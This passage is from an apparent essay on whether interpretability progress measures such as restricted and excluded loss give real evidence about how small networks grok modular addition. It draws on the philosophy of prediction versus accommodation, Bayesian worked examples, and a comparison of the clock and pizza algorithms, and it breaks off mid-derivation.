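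Subtraction looks like the easiest extension of the Fourier account. Subtracting b modulo 97 is the same as adding 97 − b, and the trigonometric identities only need a change of sign. The networks grokked subtraction, and their embeddings were concentrated on a few frequencies, as they were for addition. Furuta and colleagues then split the logits into the key frequencies, the other frequencies, and the residuals left after removing all the individual frequencies.

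| Parts of the logits kept | Loss, addition | Loss, subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Key frequencies only | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.71 |
| Key and other frequencies | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.56 |
| Key frequencies and residuals | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Everything except key frequencies | 5.4 | 21.9 |

For modular addition, the loss is lower with the key frequencies alone than with the full logits. For subtraction, the key frequencies are necessary but not sufficient. Removing them raises the loss to 21.9, and restricting the logits to them raises it from almost zero to 0.71. Furuta and colleagues emphasize "dependent" frequencies, which are not key frequencies but make restricted loss worse when removed. However, adding the other frequencies back barely helps, whereas adding the residuals back lowers the loss to 5.3 × 10⁻⁶, so the residuals seem to matter much more.

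This failure shows that a network can grok a closely related task, have a few dominant frequencies, and still fail when restricted to them. The networks trained on addition could have failed in the same way, but they did not. This strengthens the evidence from the final ablation, which tests the finished network, but not the evidence from the path that restricted loss took during training.

Another result from Furuta and colleagues shows that a progress curve can look right when the account behind it is incomplete. They introduced Fourier Frequency Density, the share of cosine and sine components that are more than half as large as the largest one. In the embedding, this density falls as test accuracy improves for both addition and subtraction. A falling density therefore can't distinguish a network whose key frequencies suffice from one whose key frequencies don't.

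The timing of the density's fall also depends on the threshold. With a threshold below one half, the density started to fall only after test accuracy had reached 100%, and with a threshold above one half it converged too early. Furuta and colleagues chose one half after seeing this, so the close match in timing between the density and test accuracy is partly a result of their choice. For multiplication the density never falls, and they use a different measure, the Fourier Coefficient Ratio, which is low when each frequency is mostly cosine or mostly sine. Their criterion is that at least one of the two measures should fall, which is easier to satisfy than a prediction, made beforehand, that a particular one will fall.

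### Structure that is present but not used

A measure that keeps only the hypothesized part of a network can score well even when the whole network does not. The clearest example is in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*. Swaroop (2026) trained networks with a single hidden layer of 256 neurons on addition modulo 97, and in some runs replaced up to 30% of the training answers with random wrong ones. At 30%, the final networks got only 0.40% of unseen questions right, which is worse than guessing.

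Swaroop then rebuilt each network from idealized waves. For each neuron, the procedure keeps only the strongest frequency in the input weights and the phase (the sideways shift) of the strongest wave in the weights for a, for b and for the output. It then replaces the weights with clean waves of equal size and sets the biases to zero. The best version used square waves for the inputs, which resemble what these networks learn, and cosines for the outputs. The networks that had scored 0.40% scored 95.8% on average across 15 random seeds when rebuilt this way.

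Swaroop tested whether the procedure would build a working adder out of any weights by applying it to random ones. Accuracy was about 1 in 97, as expected from guessing, so the information had to come from training. The final networks also show direct evidence of wave structure. At every noise level, the output phase of the strongly periodic neurons is almost exactly the sum of their two input phases, as addition requires.

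The results from earlier in training are harder to interpret. At the first checkpoint with 99% training accuracy, networks trained on clean answers got essentially no unseen questions right, but their rebuilt versions scored 85%. Swaroop concludes that the algorithm is already largely encoded during memorization and that grokking sharpens it. Yet in three such networks examined more closely, no neuron passed the threshold for being periodic, and the average periodicity score was 2.57, within the range of 2 to 3 typical of random values. When the rebuilding procedure kept the sizes and biases the networks had learned, accuracy at this checkpoint fell to 55%. Setting every wave to the same size evidently accounts for some of the rebuilt networks' accuracy, because it turns faint traces into full-strength components.

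The random-weights control also can't test whether stored answers alone could be enough to favor the right answer here, because random weights contain no stored answers. If 30% of the idealized memorizing network's stored answers are wrong, spread evenly over the other candidates, then for each sum the right answer has an average logit of 0.21M and each wrong answer about 0.0008M. With M = 18.5 and all 56 frequencies kept, the right answer still leads by about 3.9 on every question, although the network itself can only guess on unseen ones.

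This arithmetic applies to logits, so it doesn't carry over directly to Swaroop's procedure, which works on weights. A more demanding control would freeze the input weights at random values, train only the output weights, and then run the same extraction. If the rebuilt network did well, high accuracy after extraction would not show that training had built the algorithm. For now, the early checkpoints show that the weights contain enough information to recover the rule, which is weaker than showing that the network already has a working circuit for it.

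The procedure can also fail to detect a working algorithm. Networks with tanh neurons, whose output follows a smooth S-shaped curve, reached 99.6% accuracy on unseen questions, but their rebuilt versions scored 0.8%, close to chance. Their phases follow the expected relation only up to a half turn, so the standard formula gives many neurons the wrong sign. A low score therefore shows only that the network doesn't match this formula.

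### Controlling for scale

As a control, we could rescale the logits to a common size at every checkpoint before splitting them into frequencies, which would make restricted loss more informative. In the idealized memorizing network, restricted loss would then stay constant however large M became. Rescaling has to come before the split. If we chose the best scale after the split, we could drive the memorizing network's restricted loss to zero, because its restricted logits are already highest for the right answer.

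A simpler option is to track the share of the logits' variance that the five cosine terms explain. For the memorizing network, this share is 10 × 0.3/113, or about 2.7%, at any value of M. For the finished main network, it is 95%. A steady rise from 2.7% to 95% during the plateau would be good evidence of gradual formation, because growing logits couldn't explain it. The closest measure in the original paper is the Gini coefficient, which doesn't depend on the overall size of the weights. Because it rose mostly during cleanup, it puts more of the change late in training than excluded loss does.

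The blog post *Seeking an “Effective Loss” for Grokking in Modular Addition* (Liu, 2026) is a case study of how much scale can matter for a different measure. Liu examined 251 checkpoints from one main run of a small network on addition modulo 23. The post builds on the theory in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which each neuron's output phase $\psi$ moves towards twice its input phase $\varphi$. The mismatch is $D = 2\varphi - \psi$, so $\cos D$ is 1 when $\psi$ and $2\varphi$ are perfectly aligned.

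Liu's raw score adds up $\cos D$ over all neurons and frequencies, multiplying each term by the squared size of its input wave and the squared size of its output wave. Doubling every weight in the network multiplies this score by 16 without changing the alignment. The normalized score divides by the sum of these factors, which removes the effect of scale.

The raw score rose early, peaked at epoch 9,400 and then declined. The peak came shortly before test accuracy reached 95% at epoch 10,400. The normalized score was close to its maximum of 1 well before then and had no such peak. The neurons were already aligned, so the peak in the raw score mostly reflects changes in the size of the waves, though on its own it would look like an early sign of grokking.

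Simple measures of size tracked test accuracy at least as well as the raw mechanistic score did. Over the whole run, the raw score had a correlation of 0.85 with test accuracy. The correlation was also 0.85 for the same sum of wave sizes without the alignment term, and 0.94 for the overall size of the weights. After training accuracy reached its ceiling, the normalized score had a correlation of 0.94 with test accuracy, but its coefficient was slightly negative in a regression over the full run that included the measures of size. Liu concludes that the evidence for a positive effect of alignment alone is weak.

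The case study is one run on a very small task, and the score depends heavily on technical choices. Two conventions for reading Fourier coefficients from the same weights gave raw scores with a correlation of −0.99, so one rose when the other fell. The case study does show that a measure derived from a mechanism can follow generalization closely while adding little to a plain measurement of weight size, but it doesn't show that restricted or excluded loss has the same problem.

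### Random frequencies, and frequencies chosen in advance

Another useful control is to compute the same curves with randomly chosen frequencies. In the idealized memorizing network, any five frequencies give a restricted loss of about 4.25. If a real network is building a mechanism on its eventual key frequencies, its restricted loss should fall further with those frequencies than with five random ones. The gap between the two curves would then be a better progress measure than either curve alone.

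*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports this comparison for networks trained on addition modulo 31, which has 15 frequencies. The researchers used two learning rules, with five seeds each, and kept or removed between 2 and 14 frequencies in the trained networks. They compared the frequencies with the most weight in the first layer against random sets, averaging over 20 random draws per network. Keeping the top frequencies always preserved more accuracy than keeping random ones, and removing them always reduced accuracy more. This supports the claim that trained networks depend on particular frequencies. Repeating the comparison at every checkpoint would show when that dependence begins.

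Random frequencies don't fully solve the selection problem, though. The key frequencies are identified after training, so tracing them back through earlier checkpoints will tend to show them growing relative to the others. Researchers could avoid this by choosing the frequencies early, for example at the end of memorization, and then computing restricted loss on the remaining checkpoints. If the network later relied on other frequencies, the curve would not fall as predicted.

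It may even be possible to choose the key frequencies before training. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024) found that the frequencies that survive in the embedding tend to be those with a stronger signal in the random starting weights. The theory in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* also includes the starting phases. In Liu's summary, a frequency has an advantage if it starts out larger or if its phases start out closer to alignment. Neither result guarantees the right list of key frequencies for a given transformer, and because the list could be wrong, the resulting curve would be a real test.

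Some tasks require no selection. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) adapts restricted and excluded loss to a task whose correct rule is a fixed checkerboard pattern on a 48 × 48 grid, so the researchers know which component to keep before training begins. This avoids the problem of selecting components after training, but not the problem of averaging. If a network stores correct answers for a representative share of the grid, its checkerboard component will favour the right answer everywhere, just as keeping all 56 frequencies did for addition. Excluded loss is therefore still more informative than restricted loss, even when researchers fix the component in advance.

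*Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) goes further and derives the course of learning from a theory of training. It studies a two-layer network on addition modulo 20, where the inputs encode the numbers using three cosine waves of different strengths. The theory predicts that the network will learn these frequencies one at a time, strongest first, with a plateau before each. The researchers ran the theoretical model from the real network's starting weights and plotted the two together. As predicted, the network learned the dominant frequencies first, and its neurons grouped by frequency. The order is easier to predict here than in the original experiment, because the encoding makes some frequencies stronger from the outset, whereas giving each number its own symbol favours none. But the theory predicted the order and course of learning without using the finished network, so the real run could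 have contradicted it at any stage.

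## How much should a correct prediction about training count?

Excluded loss could easily have failed to rise during the plateau, so its rise is evidence of something. Working out how strong that evidence is, and which hypothesis it supports, takes some probability theory. It also leads into a long-running debate in the philosophy of science about whether a theory gains extra support from predicting a result that its author didn't use in building it.

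### Bayes' rule in odds form

Let H be the hypothesis that a network contains a particular mechanism, R a rival explanation, and E the curve that the researchers observed. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(R\mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(R)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid R)}$$

The left-hand side is the odds of H against R after seeing the curve. The first factor on the right is the odds before seeing it. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the curve if H is true divided by its probability if R is true. Seeing the curve multiplies the odds by this ratio, so if both hypotheses make the curve 99% probable, the odds don't change.

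The prior odds already account for the ablations of the finished network, so the likelihoods should be the probabilities of the earlier part of the curve, given its endpoint.

Most researchers have already seen the curve by the time they ask what it supports. Strictly speaking, its probability for them is then 1 whichever hypothesis is true, so it can't change the odds. Eric Barnes's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) describes Colin Howson's remedy, which is to use the probabilities one would have assigned without knowing the result. For training curves, these probabilities are rough guesses, and hindsight makes it easy to guess too high.

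### A worked example

Suppose measurements on a finished network have ruled out all but three hypotheses. The favoured one is that the network combines its key frequencies using the trigonometric identities. The main rival is that it uses the same frequencies but combines them in another way. The third is a mechanism that would not grow gradually, perhaps because it forms late in training and all at once. The researchers then observe a gradual curve.

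| Hypothesis | Probability before | Probability of the curve | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured mechanism | 0.45 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.497 |
| Rival with the same frequencies | 0.45 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.497 |
| Mechanism that would not grow gradually | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.007 |

The products add up to 0.725, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. The successful prediction raised the odds of the favoured mechanism against the third hypothesis from 4.5 to 72, but left its odds against the main rival even. The favoured mechanism's probability rose by less than 0.05, and this kind of evidence could never have taken it past 0.5, because even a curve that ruled out the third hypothesis would only have divided its 0.10 equally between the other two.

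The curve favours the mechanism being right over its being wrong by a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. The curve had a probability of 0.8 if the mechanism is right and about 0.66 if it is wrong, because the main rival is by far the most probable alternative. Reporting the likelihood ratio of 16 against the third hypothesis as the strength of the evidence for the mechanism would therefore be misleading.

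A much less confident prediction could provide stronger evidence. Suppose some other measurement has a 30% chance of coming out a certain way if the favoured mechanism is right and a 3% chance if either alternative is right. If it comes out that way, the probability of the favoured mechanism rises from 0.497 to about 0.91, even though we would have expected a different result.

Barnes reports that Alan Musgrave proposed in 1974 that a consequence of a theory is novel only if the best available rival does not share it. By this definition, gradual growth is not a novel prediction of the trigonometric identities if the rival with the same frequencies would also grow gradually.

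### Prediction and accommodation

Most of the debate uses a different definition of novelty, which concerns how researchers arrived at the hypothesis. *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* (Dellsén 2025) gives the now-standard version. A hypothesis accommodates data if someone designed it to fit them, and predicts data if it fits them without having been designed to. A hypothesis can therefore predict data that were already known. Astronomers knew about the slow shift in Mercury's orbit well before general relativity, but philosophers often say that the theory predicted it, because Einstein seems not to have used the shift to construct the theory. They call such evidence use-novel.

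This definition suits progress measures, because they are computed on saved checkpoints after the training run is over. The key frequencies came from the finished network, so the final values of restricted and excluded loss are accommodation, while the earlier values are use-novel with respect to the choice of frequencies. But the long plateau in test loss was the puzzle the researchers set out to explain, so any account of training they proposed was bound to fit it.

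On the strictest view, accommodated data give a hypothesis no support. Ronald Giere argued that such data had no chance of refuting the hypothesis, which would make the good final value of restricted loss worthless as evidence. Howson (1990), in *Fitting your theory to the facts*, replied that Giere had confused an experiment with its outcome, because the experiment could have turned out differently. In his counterexample, we draw many tickets with replacement from an urn containing an unknown proportion of black tickets, then hypothesize that the proportion in the urn is close to the proportion we drew. The data support this hypothesis very well, even though we built it from them.

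Reading the key frequencies off a trained network is a similar kind of estimate. If we already know that the network uses a few frequencies, the weights are excellent evidence about which ones. Dellsén adds that the strict view has absurd consequences. On that view, a well-supported hypothesis would lose all its support if someone revised it to fit one more result, because the revised version was designed to fit the old results as well as the new one.

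#### Worrall: which data did the hypothesis need?

The urn example works because we know how the draws were made and only the proportion is unknown. John Worrall's account of accommodation is about this kind of background knowledge. In his view, a theory has a core and some free parameters. His standard example is the wave theory of light, whose core leaves open the wavelength of the light from a sodium lamp. Physicists can calculate that wavelength from the bright and dark fringes the light makes after passing through two slits. The fringes then support the theory with that wavelength filled in, but only if the wave theory has independent support. By themselves, they provide little evidence about whether light is a wave. If the completed theory then correctly predicts the pattern from a single slit, that result supports both the completed theory and its core, with no such condition.

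The core of the Fourier account is that the network adds by combining rotations at a few frequencies, and the list of frequencies is the free parameter. The data used to choose the list support "the network rotates at frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52" only if we have other reasons to think that it rotates at all. The earlier checkpoints were not used to choose the list, so Worrall could count the path of the curves as unconditional support, provided that the path follows from the theory.

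Critics object that it is odd for a theory's standing to depend on what its author knew or intended, an objection Barnes quotes from Jarrett Leplin. Worrall answers that a theory's standing depends on whether it needed the data, which is a matter of logic, and not on whether its author used them. His later paper, *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, explicitly denies that it matters whether the theory or the evidence came first. By this standard, the variant of excluded loss that checks all 56 frequencies is better than the published one, because it doesn't need the list.

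A harder problem for Worrall is telling when a prediction follows from the core together with "natural" auxiliary assumptions, as he requires. This is fairly clear for planets that seem to move backwards in the sky. If the earth is a planet, we should expect to see this whenever it passes another one, whereas Ptolemy's astronomers had to add extra circles to get the same effect. It is much less clear whether gradual growth follows naturally from a mechanism that doesn't describe training.

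#### Hitchcock and Sober: is the measure overfitted?

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is a defective method only when it fails to guard against overfitting, that is, against fitting the noise in the data along with the pattern. They use a result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, who showed that, under certain assumptions, one can estimate how well a model will predict new data by

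$$\log P(\text{data}\mid \text{best-fitting version of the model}) - k$$

where $k$ is the number of adjustable parameters. An extra parameter is worth having only if it makes the data more than about 2.7 times as probable.

Barnes describes their example of two scientists with the same data. Penny proposes a theory from the first part of the data and accurately predicts the rest, while Annie sees all the data before proposing hers. If they propose the same theory, or if we can calculate both scores, it doesn't matter who predicted and who accommodated. If we don't know the theories or how the scientists arrived at them, Penny's success is a reason to trust her theory more, because it suggests that she did not overfit.

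Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, point out that the score can't fully replace successful predictions. It applies only under assumptions that can't be tested with the score itself, and there is no formal rule for counting parameters. For example, someone can turn a complicated polynomial into a model with one adjustable parameter by setting all the other coefficients by hand.

Progress measures have the same weakness. If a measure's definition names five frequencies, the choice of those frequencies is a hidden parameter, since there are about 3.8 million ways to choose 5 frequencies out of 56. The threshold that Furuta and colleagues chose for their frequency density is another. Hitchcock and Sober would presumably have little objection to a measure built from one finished network if its builders then applied the same procedure, unchanged, to new training runs. Each network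 has its own frequencies, so the builders would reuse the rule for choosing them rather than the list itself.

Even then, avoiding overfitting would settle only part of the question. Douglas and Magnus distinguish between data, such as individual readings; phenomena, the stable patterns behind the data; and theories, which explain those patterns. They argue that Akaike's score helps with the step from data to phenomena. Here it could help show that the gradual growth is real, but finding out which mechanism grew is part of the next step, from phenomena to theory.

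#### Mayo: would the test have caught the error?

Deborah Mayo judges a test by its severity. A test is severe if the hypothesis would probably have failed it if the hypothesis were false. Giere argues that a hypothesis built from data is bound to fit them "no matter what", and Mayo answers that this phrase has two meanings. If we average a class's test scores and propose that the result is the class average, our hypothesis is bound to fit whatever the scores are, but it would not have fitted if it were false. It has therefore passed an extremely severe test, even though we built it from the same scores we used to test it.

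Mayo objects to a different practice, in which researchers search a large body of data for a pattern and then treat it as if they had set out to test it. Her example is a study that compared many childhood experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits. With so many comparisons, some strong correlations were likely to turn up by chance. Researchers can easily do the same with saved checkpoints, by computing dozens of quantities and publishing the one that moves before test loss. The reader can't judge how severe the test was without knowing how many quantities they tried.

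By Mayo's standard, excluded loss provided a fairly severe test of the claim that the network came to depend on its key frequencies, because excluded loss would probably not have risen if the claim were false. It did not provide such a test of the claim about the trigonometric identities, because the main rival explanation would probably have produced the same curve.

Hitchcock and Sober complain that Mayo uses one definition of severity for the class average and another for the search through correlations. Mayo replied that both belong to a single conception. Whoever is right, the probability of a curve if a mechanism were absent is hard to estimate because it depends on what the network would be doing instead. A severe test therefore needs a list of rival explanations, as a likelihood ratio does.

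#### White: what does success say about the method?

A thought experiment by Patrick Maher gives the strongest intuitive case for prediction. One person watches 99 coin flips, recites the results, and then predicts that the 100th will be heads. Another writes down predictions for all 100 flips in advance and gets the first 99 right. Most people would trust only the second person about the last flip, because 99 lucky guesses are so improbable that this person must have some reliable method.

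Roger White (2003) generalizes the idea by comparing a theorist to an archer. A theory's fit with the data is evidence that the theorist's way of choosing theories is well aimed at the truth, but only if she didn't design the theory to fit. White thinks some advantage remains even for an observer who knows all the evidence, because nobody can fully judge how reliable their own methods are.

On this view, a correct prediction about training counts in favor of the method behind it, which here means using Fourier analysis to infer a mechanism from a network's weights. But someone who believed in the rival mechanism with the same frequencies would have made the same prediction. The success shows that the method is good at finding the frequencies a network depends on, but not whether it is good at finding what the network does with them. Luck also becomes a better explanation when many people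 make predictions. Douglas and Magnus cite a version of the coin example in which a community makes forecasts. If the community is large enough, the successful forecaster seems merely lucky, like a lottery winner.

#### Howson: does prediction matter at all?

Howson, like John Maynard Keynes before him, holds that predictions seem to count for more only because the theories that make them tend to be more probable to begin with. Suppose two frameworks each have a probability of 0.2 before the experiment. The first entails the result. The second has a free parameter with ten equally probable values, only one of which entails the result. Filling in that value after seeing the result gives a hypothesis that fits perfectly, but its probability before the experiment was only 0.02, so it ends up one-tenth as probable as the first framework. The difference arises because the parameter could have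 had nine other values, so it doesn't matter whether we filled in the value before or after seeing the result.

For a training curve, the free parameter is the account of how training builds the mechanism. Suppose a researcher would have accepted an abrupt, gradual or late curve as equally compatible with the mechanism. The probability of the gradual curve was then about 0.33, and the researcher can't claim after seeing the curve that it was 0.8. Howson would judge a measure built from a finished network by these probabilities alone, even though the earlier checkpoints were use-novel.

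The trouble with this position is that it requires the probabilities to be known. Douglas and Magnus argue that working scientists never have complete information, so a successful prediction gives them an assurance they couldn't get from inspecting the theory. A prediction stated in advance shows which curves the researcher would have counted as failures, whereas a paper written afterwards may not. Barnes notes that even strong critics of predictivism (the view that predictions support theories better than accommodations do) tend to accept that prediction can be a sign of other virtues.

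Dellsén argues that accommodation can be a good sign too, because nobody could have manipulated data to support a hypothesis that didn't exist yet. A similar argument applies to selecting favorable data, which is a milder problem. Someone who saved a training run before thinking of the Fourier account cannot have picked it for its smoothly rising excluded loss.

These philosophers disagree about how much the choice of frequencies should lower our confidence in the curves. None of their positions would help us choose between the favoured mechanism and its main rival in the worked example, where both make the curve equally probable.

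### A mechanism alone predicts no curve

The worked example gave a gradual curve a probability of 0.8 under the favoured mechanism. That figure depends on an assumption about training, such as that the mechanism grows a little at a time. Scientific predictions often depend on such assumptions. Douglas and Magnus note that theories yield definite predictions only together with background assumptions, and Dellsén remarks that any proposition entails any other if you can add the right premises.

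If the prediction fails, the researcher can therefore give up the assumption and keep the mechanism. To see how much difference this makes, suppose the finished network has made us 90% sure of the mechanism, and we are 60% sure that the mechanism, if it is real, would grow gradually.

| Possibility | Probability before | Probability of an abrupt curve | Probability of a gradual curve |
|---|---|---|---|
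| Mechanism present, gradual growth assumed correctly | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Mechanism present, gradual growth assumed wrongly | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Mechanism absent | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

If the curve is abrupt, the probability of the mechanism falls only from 0.900 to 0.898. The result counts almost entirely against the assumption, whose probability given the mechanism drops from 0.60 to 0.08. If the curve is gradual, as predicted, the probability of the mechanism rises only to 0.901. Both changes are small because the probabilities after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is, must average to the probability before. A successful prediction can therefore raise confidence a lot only if a failure would have lowered it a lot, or if success was improbable to start with.

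The test becomes much better if we have independent reasons to believe the assumption. Suppose we were 99% sure that the mechanism, if present, would grow gradually. An abrupt curve would then lower the mechanism's probability from 0.90 to 0.57, and a gradual one would raise it to 0.93. Boursier and colleagues' theory of slow drift is a start, but it describes the overall movement of the weights rather than the growth of any particular mechanism.

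A similar problem arises in linguistics, where researchers often attribute people's errors to limits of memory or attention, so that the errors don't count against a theory of what the speakers know. Millière and Buckner point out that such explanations need independent support, which researchers rarely provide, because otherwise anyone can use them to protect a theory from contrary evidence. An interpretability researcher who finds an abrupt curve could similarly propose that the parts of the mechanism formed gradually but did not affect the logits until the last part was in place. This could be true, but it would be an ad hoc rescue in Karl Popper's sense unless the researcher could test it separately, for example by looking for the unconnected parts in earlier checkpoints.

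Changing the assumption is fine if the change leads to new predictions that succeed. Douglas and Magnus give the example of argon, which at first seemed to threaten Mendeleev's periodic table because it had no place there. Chemists added a column for it. Successful predictions of neon and other noble gases soon followed, which justified a change that might otherwise have looked like a trick to save the table.

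### Counting checkpoints and seeds

A run of 40,000 epochs could supply 40,000 checkpoints, and a curve that matches the prediction at every one looks like overwhelming evidence. If each checkpoint were a separate test with a likelihood ratio of only 1.1, the first 400 would favour the mechanism by more than $10^{16}$ to 1.

But neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same network. The correct way to combine them is to ask, at each one, how probable the new value is given all the earlier values:

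$$P(E_1,\dots,E_n\mid H)=P(E_1\mid H)\,P(E_2\mid E_1,H)\cdots P(E_n\mid E_1,\dots,E_{n-1},H)$$

If excluded loss is 0.30 at epoch 5,000, it will be close to 0.30 at epoch 5,001 whichever mechanism the network contains. Almost every factor after the first few therefore contributes a likelihood ratio close to 1 between any two of the hypotheses.

A standard formula gives an idea of how much redundancy there can be. For a quantity that fluctuates around a fixed average, with a correlation of $\rho$ between each reading and the next (and $\rho^2$ between readings two steps apart, and so on), a long series of $n$ readings tells us about as much about the average as

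$$n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

independent readings would. With 40,000 readings and a correlation of 0.999, that is about 20. Training curves have trends instead of a fixed average, so this is only an illustration, and the correlation is invented. Saving more checkpoints is still useful for a different reason. It lets researchers distinguish a change that took 50 epochs from one that took 5,000.

New seeds come closer to being independent tests, because each run has to form its mechanism again, but they aren't fully independent either. In the worked example, a gradual curve had a probability of 0.8 under the favoured mechanism and only 0.05 under the third hypothesis. Suppose five seeds all produce gradual curves. If these probabilities apply afresh to each run, the likelihood ratio is $16^5$, or about a million. But the probabilities may instead express doubt about our assumptions, so that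 each mechanism would grow gradually in every run or in none. In that case, the seeds after the first add no evidence, and the ratio is still 16.

Several runs with different seeds are probably stronger evidence than one run but weaker than the same number of independent tests, because they share an architecture, an optimizer and a way of computing the measure. Anything that makes restricted loss fall in a memorizing network, for example, will do so for every seed. Different architectures, tasks and training methods would be better replications than more seeds, because they share fewer assumptions. More seeds also can't favor the mechanism over a rival explanation that makes the curve just as probable, because each run has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the product of those ratios is still 1.

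For excluded loss, the evidence from seeds is thin, because Nanda and colleagues showed it for only one of their five main runs.

### Rivals that nobody has thought of

All these calculations assume that the true mechanism is on the list. Leplin tried to deal with this by requiring that, when the successful theory first predicts the result, no alternative theory give a viable reason to expect it. Barnes reports the obvious objection that an alternative proposed later is just as much of a threat. False theories have made successful new predictions before, and philosophers who doubt that predictive success is a sign of truth have cited Ptolemaic astronomy as an example.

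We can add a fourth hypothesis to the worked example, "some mechanism that nobody has proposed". We give it a probability of 0.20 and reduce the other three in proportion, to 0.36, 0.36 and 0.08. We don't know how probable the curve would be under this hypothesis, because we don't know what the mechanism is. If the curve would be impossible under it, the favoured mechanism ends up with a probability of 0.50, as before. If the curve would be certain, that probability is 0.37. In both cases, the favoured mechanism and its main rival are equally probable. Allowing for an unknown mechanism can therefore change the probability that a listed hypothesis is true without changing the odds between the listed hypotheses.

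The figure of 0.20 is also hard to justify. Barnes (2022), in *Notes to Prediction versus Accommodation*, makes a related point about science in general, where we have no information about how often the theories people propose are true. For neural networks, the exhaustive search in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* gives some idea, since it always found more than one explanation that passed. It would be optimistic to assume that larger networks have fewer.

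A correct prediction about training should count most when it would probably have failed under almost any other mechanism, including those nobody has described. Correctly predicting that a progress measure will grow smoothly is weak evidence, because training changes the weights in small steps and weight decay acts on them throughout, so many quantities unrelated to the hypothesized mechanism will also change smoothly.

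## Can the measures tell the Fourier algorithm from its rivals in modular addition?

Restricted and excluded loss depend only on a network's logits, so two networks with the same logits at every checkpoint have identical curves, even if they compute those logits differently. A rival to the Fourier multiplication algorithm can also produce similar curves with different logits, as long as the logits differ only in a part that the measures ignore. Both cases occur in modular addition.

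### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers on addition modulo 59 and found that they don't all add in the same way. They found the Fourier multiplication algorithm, which they called the clock, in a standard one-layer transformer, Model B. They found an alternative, which they called the pizza, in Model A, which differs in having constant attention. Model A always gives a and b equal weight, so it can't use attention to multiply them.

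Both algorithms first place the numbers on a circle. The clock adds the two angles, whereas the pizza takes the point halfway between the two positions. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoints of 9 and 7 and of 10 and 6 both lie towards 8 o'clock, while the midpoint of 3 and 1 lies directly opposite, towards 2 o'clock. All three pairs add up to 4 modulo 12, and their midpoints all lie on the line through 2 and 8 o'clock. Each possible sum has its own line through the centre, so the network can find the answer from the line the midpoint is on. The regions around these lines look like pizza slices.

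For a frequency $k$, the midpoint is

$$\cos(w_k(a-b)/2)\,\big(\cos(w_k(a+b)/2),\ \sin(w_k(a+b)/2)\big)$$

Its angle is half of what the network needs, so the neurons have to double it. They can do this without multiplying a by b, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. Absolute values are easy for ReLU neurons, which output their input when it is positive and 0 otherwise. The resulting logits are

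$$|\cos(w_k(a-b)/2)|\,\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and the second is the clock algorithm's formula. The pizza algorithm's weakness is that a midpoint at the centre doesn't identify the sum. On the 12-hour clock, 11 and 5 are directly opposite each other, as are 10 and 4, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre even though their sums differ. With 59 numbers no pair is exactly opposite, but at frequency 1 the first factor is only 0.027 when a and b are 29 apart.

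A pizza network therefore needs several circles, so that pairs opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another. Model A's accuracy was 32.8% when Zhong and colleagues kept only one of its circles, and 91.4% when they kept three. Model B was still 100% accurate with three circles.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues checked the doubling step by running the neurons on every possible input, which shows that the neurons double the angle but not how they do it. The paper treats the neurons as performing numerical integration, in which each neuron contributes one term to a sum that approximates an integral.

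### Two tests for trained networks

Zhong and colleagues proposed two measures for telling the algorithms apart. One of them, gradient symmetricity, compares how a logit responds to small changes in the embedding of a and in the embedding of b. They averaged the cosine similarity between the two gradients over a random sample of 100 combinations of a, b and c. The similarity is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The pizza algorithm uses only the sum of the two embeddings, so its gradients are identical. Model A scored 99.37% and Model B 33.36%.

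Distance irrelevance looks at the logits of the right answers. In a pizza network, these should depend on a − b. The measure is

$$q = \frac{\text{average spread of the correct logits among pairs with the same } a-b}{\text{spread of the correct logits over all pairs}}$$

where spread means standard deviation. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85. Zhong and colleagues describe 0 to 0.4 as typical of the pizza and 0.4 to 1 as typical of the clock, and they treat this measure as the more decisive of the two.

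They then trained many networks that mixed constant and ordinary attention. Networks with mostly constant attention learned the pizza algorithm, and those with mostly ordinary attention learned the clock algorithm. The changeover was fairly sharp, and wider networks needed a larger share of ordinary attention to learn the clock.

We can work out from the formulas what ideal networks would score. An ideal clock's gradients differ in direction by the angle between a and b, so their average similarity over all pairs is 0. Model B's 33% is far below the pizza's score but above an ideal clock's. Zhong and colleagues suggest that some networks could use the clock on some circles and the pizza on others. An ideal clock also gives every right answer the same logit, which makes its distance irrelevance, $q$, zero divided by zero. For a trained clock network, $q$ therefore describes how the deviations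 from the clock formula are distributed.

Model A's high gradient symmetricity is weaker evidence for the pizza algorithm than it appears, because constant attention almost guarantees it. The pattern in the logits is better evidence.

### Restricted and excluded loss in a pizza network

Suppose that a network is an ideal pizza and that we compute restricted and excluded loss for it. (The calculations here are not from Zhong and colleagues.) Write $\theta$ for $w_k(a-b)$. The pizza's extra factor is then a sum of waves in a − b:

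$$|\cos(\theta/2)| = \frac{2}{\pi} + \frac{4}{3\pi}\cos\theta - \frac{4}{15\pi}\cos 2\theta + \dots$$

The restricted logits keep the four products of waves at each key frequency. Multiplying the constant $2/\pi$ by $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ gives a combination of exactly those products. Multiplying the next term by it gives

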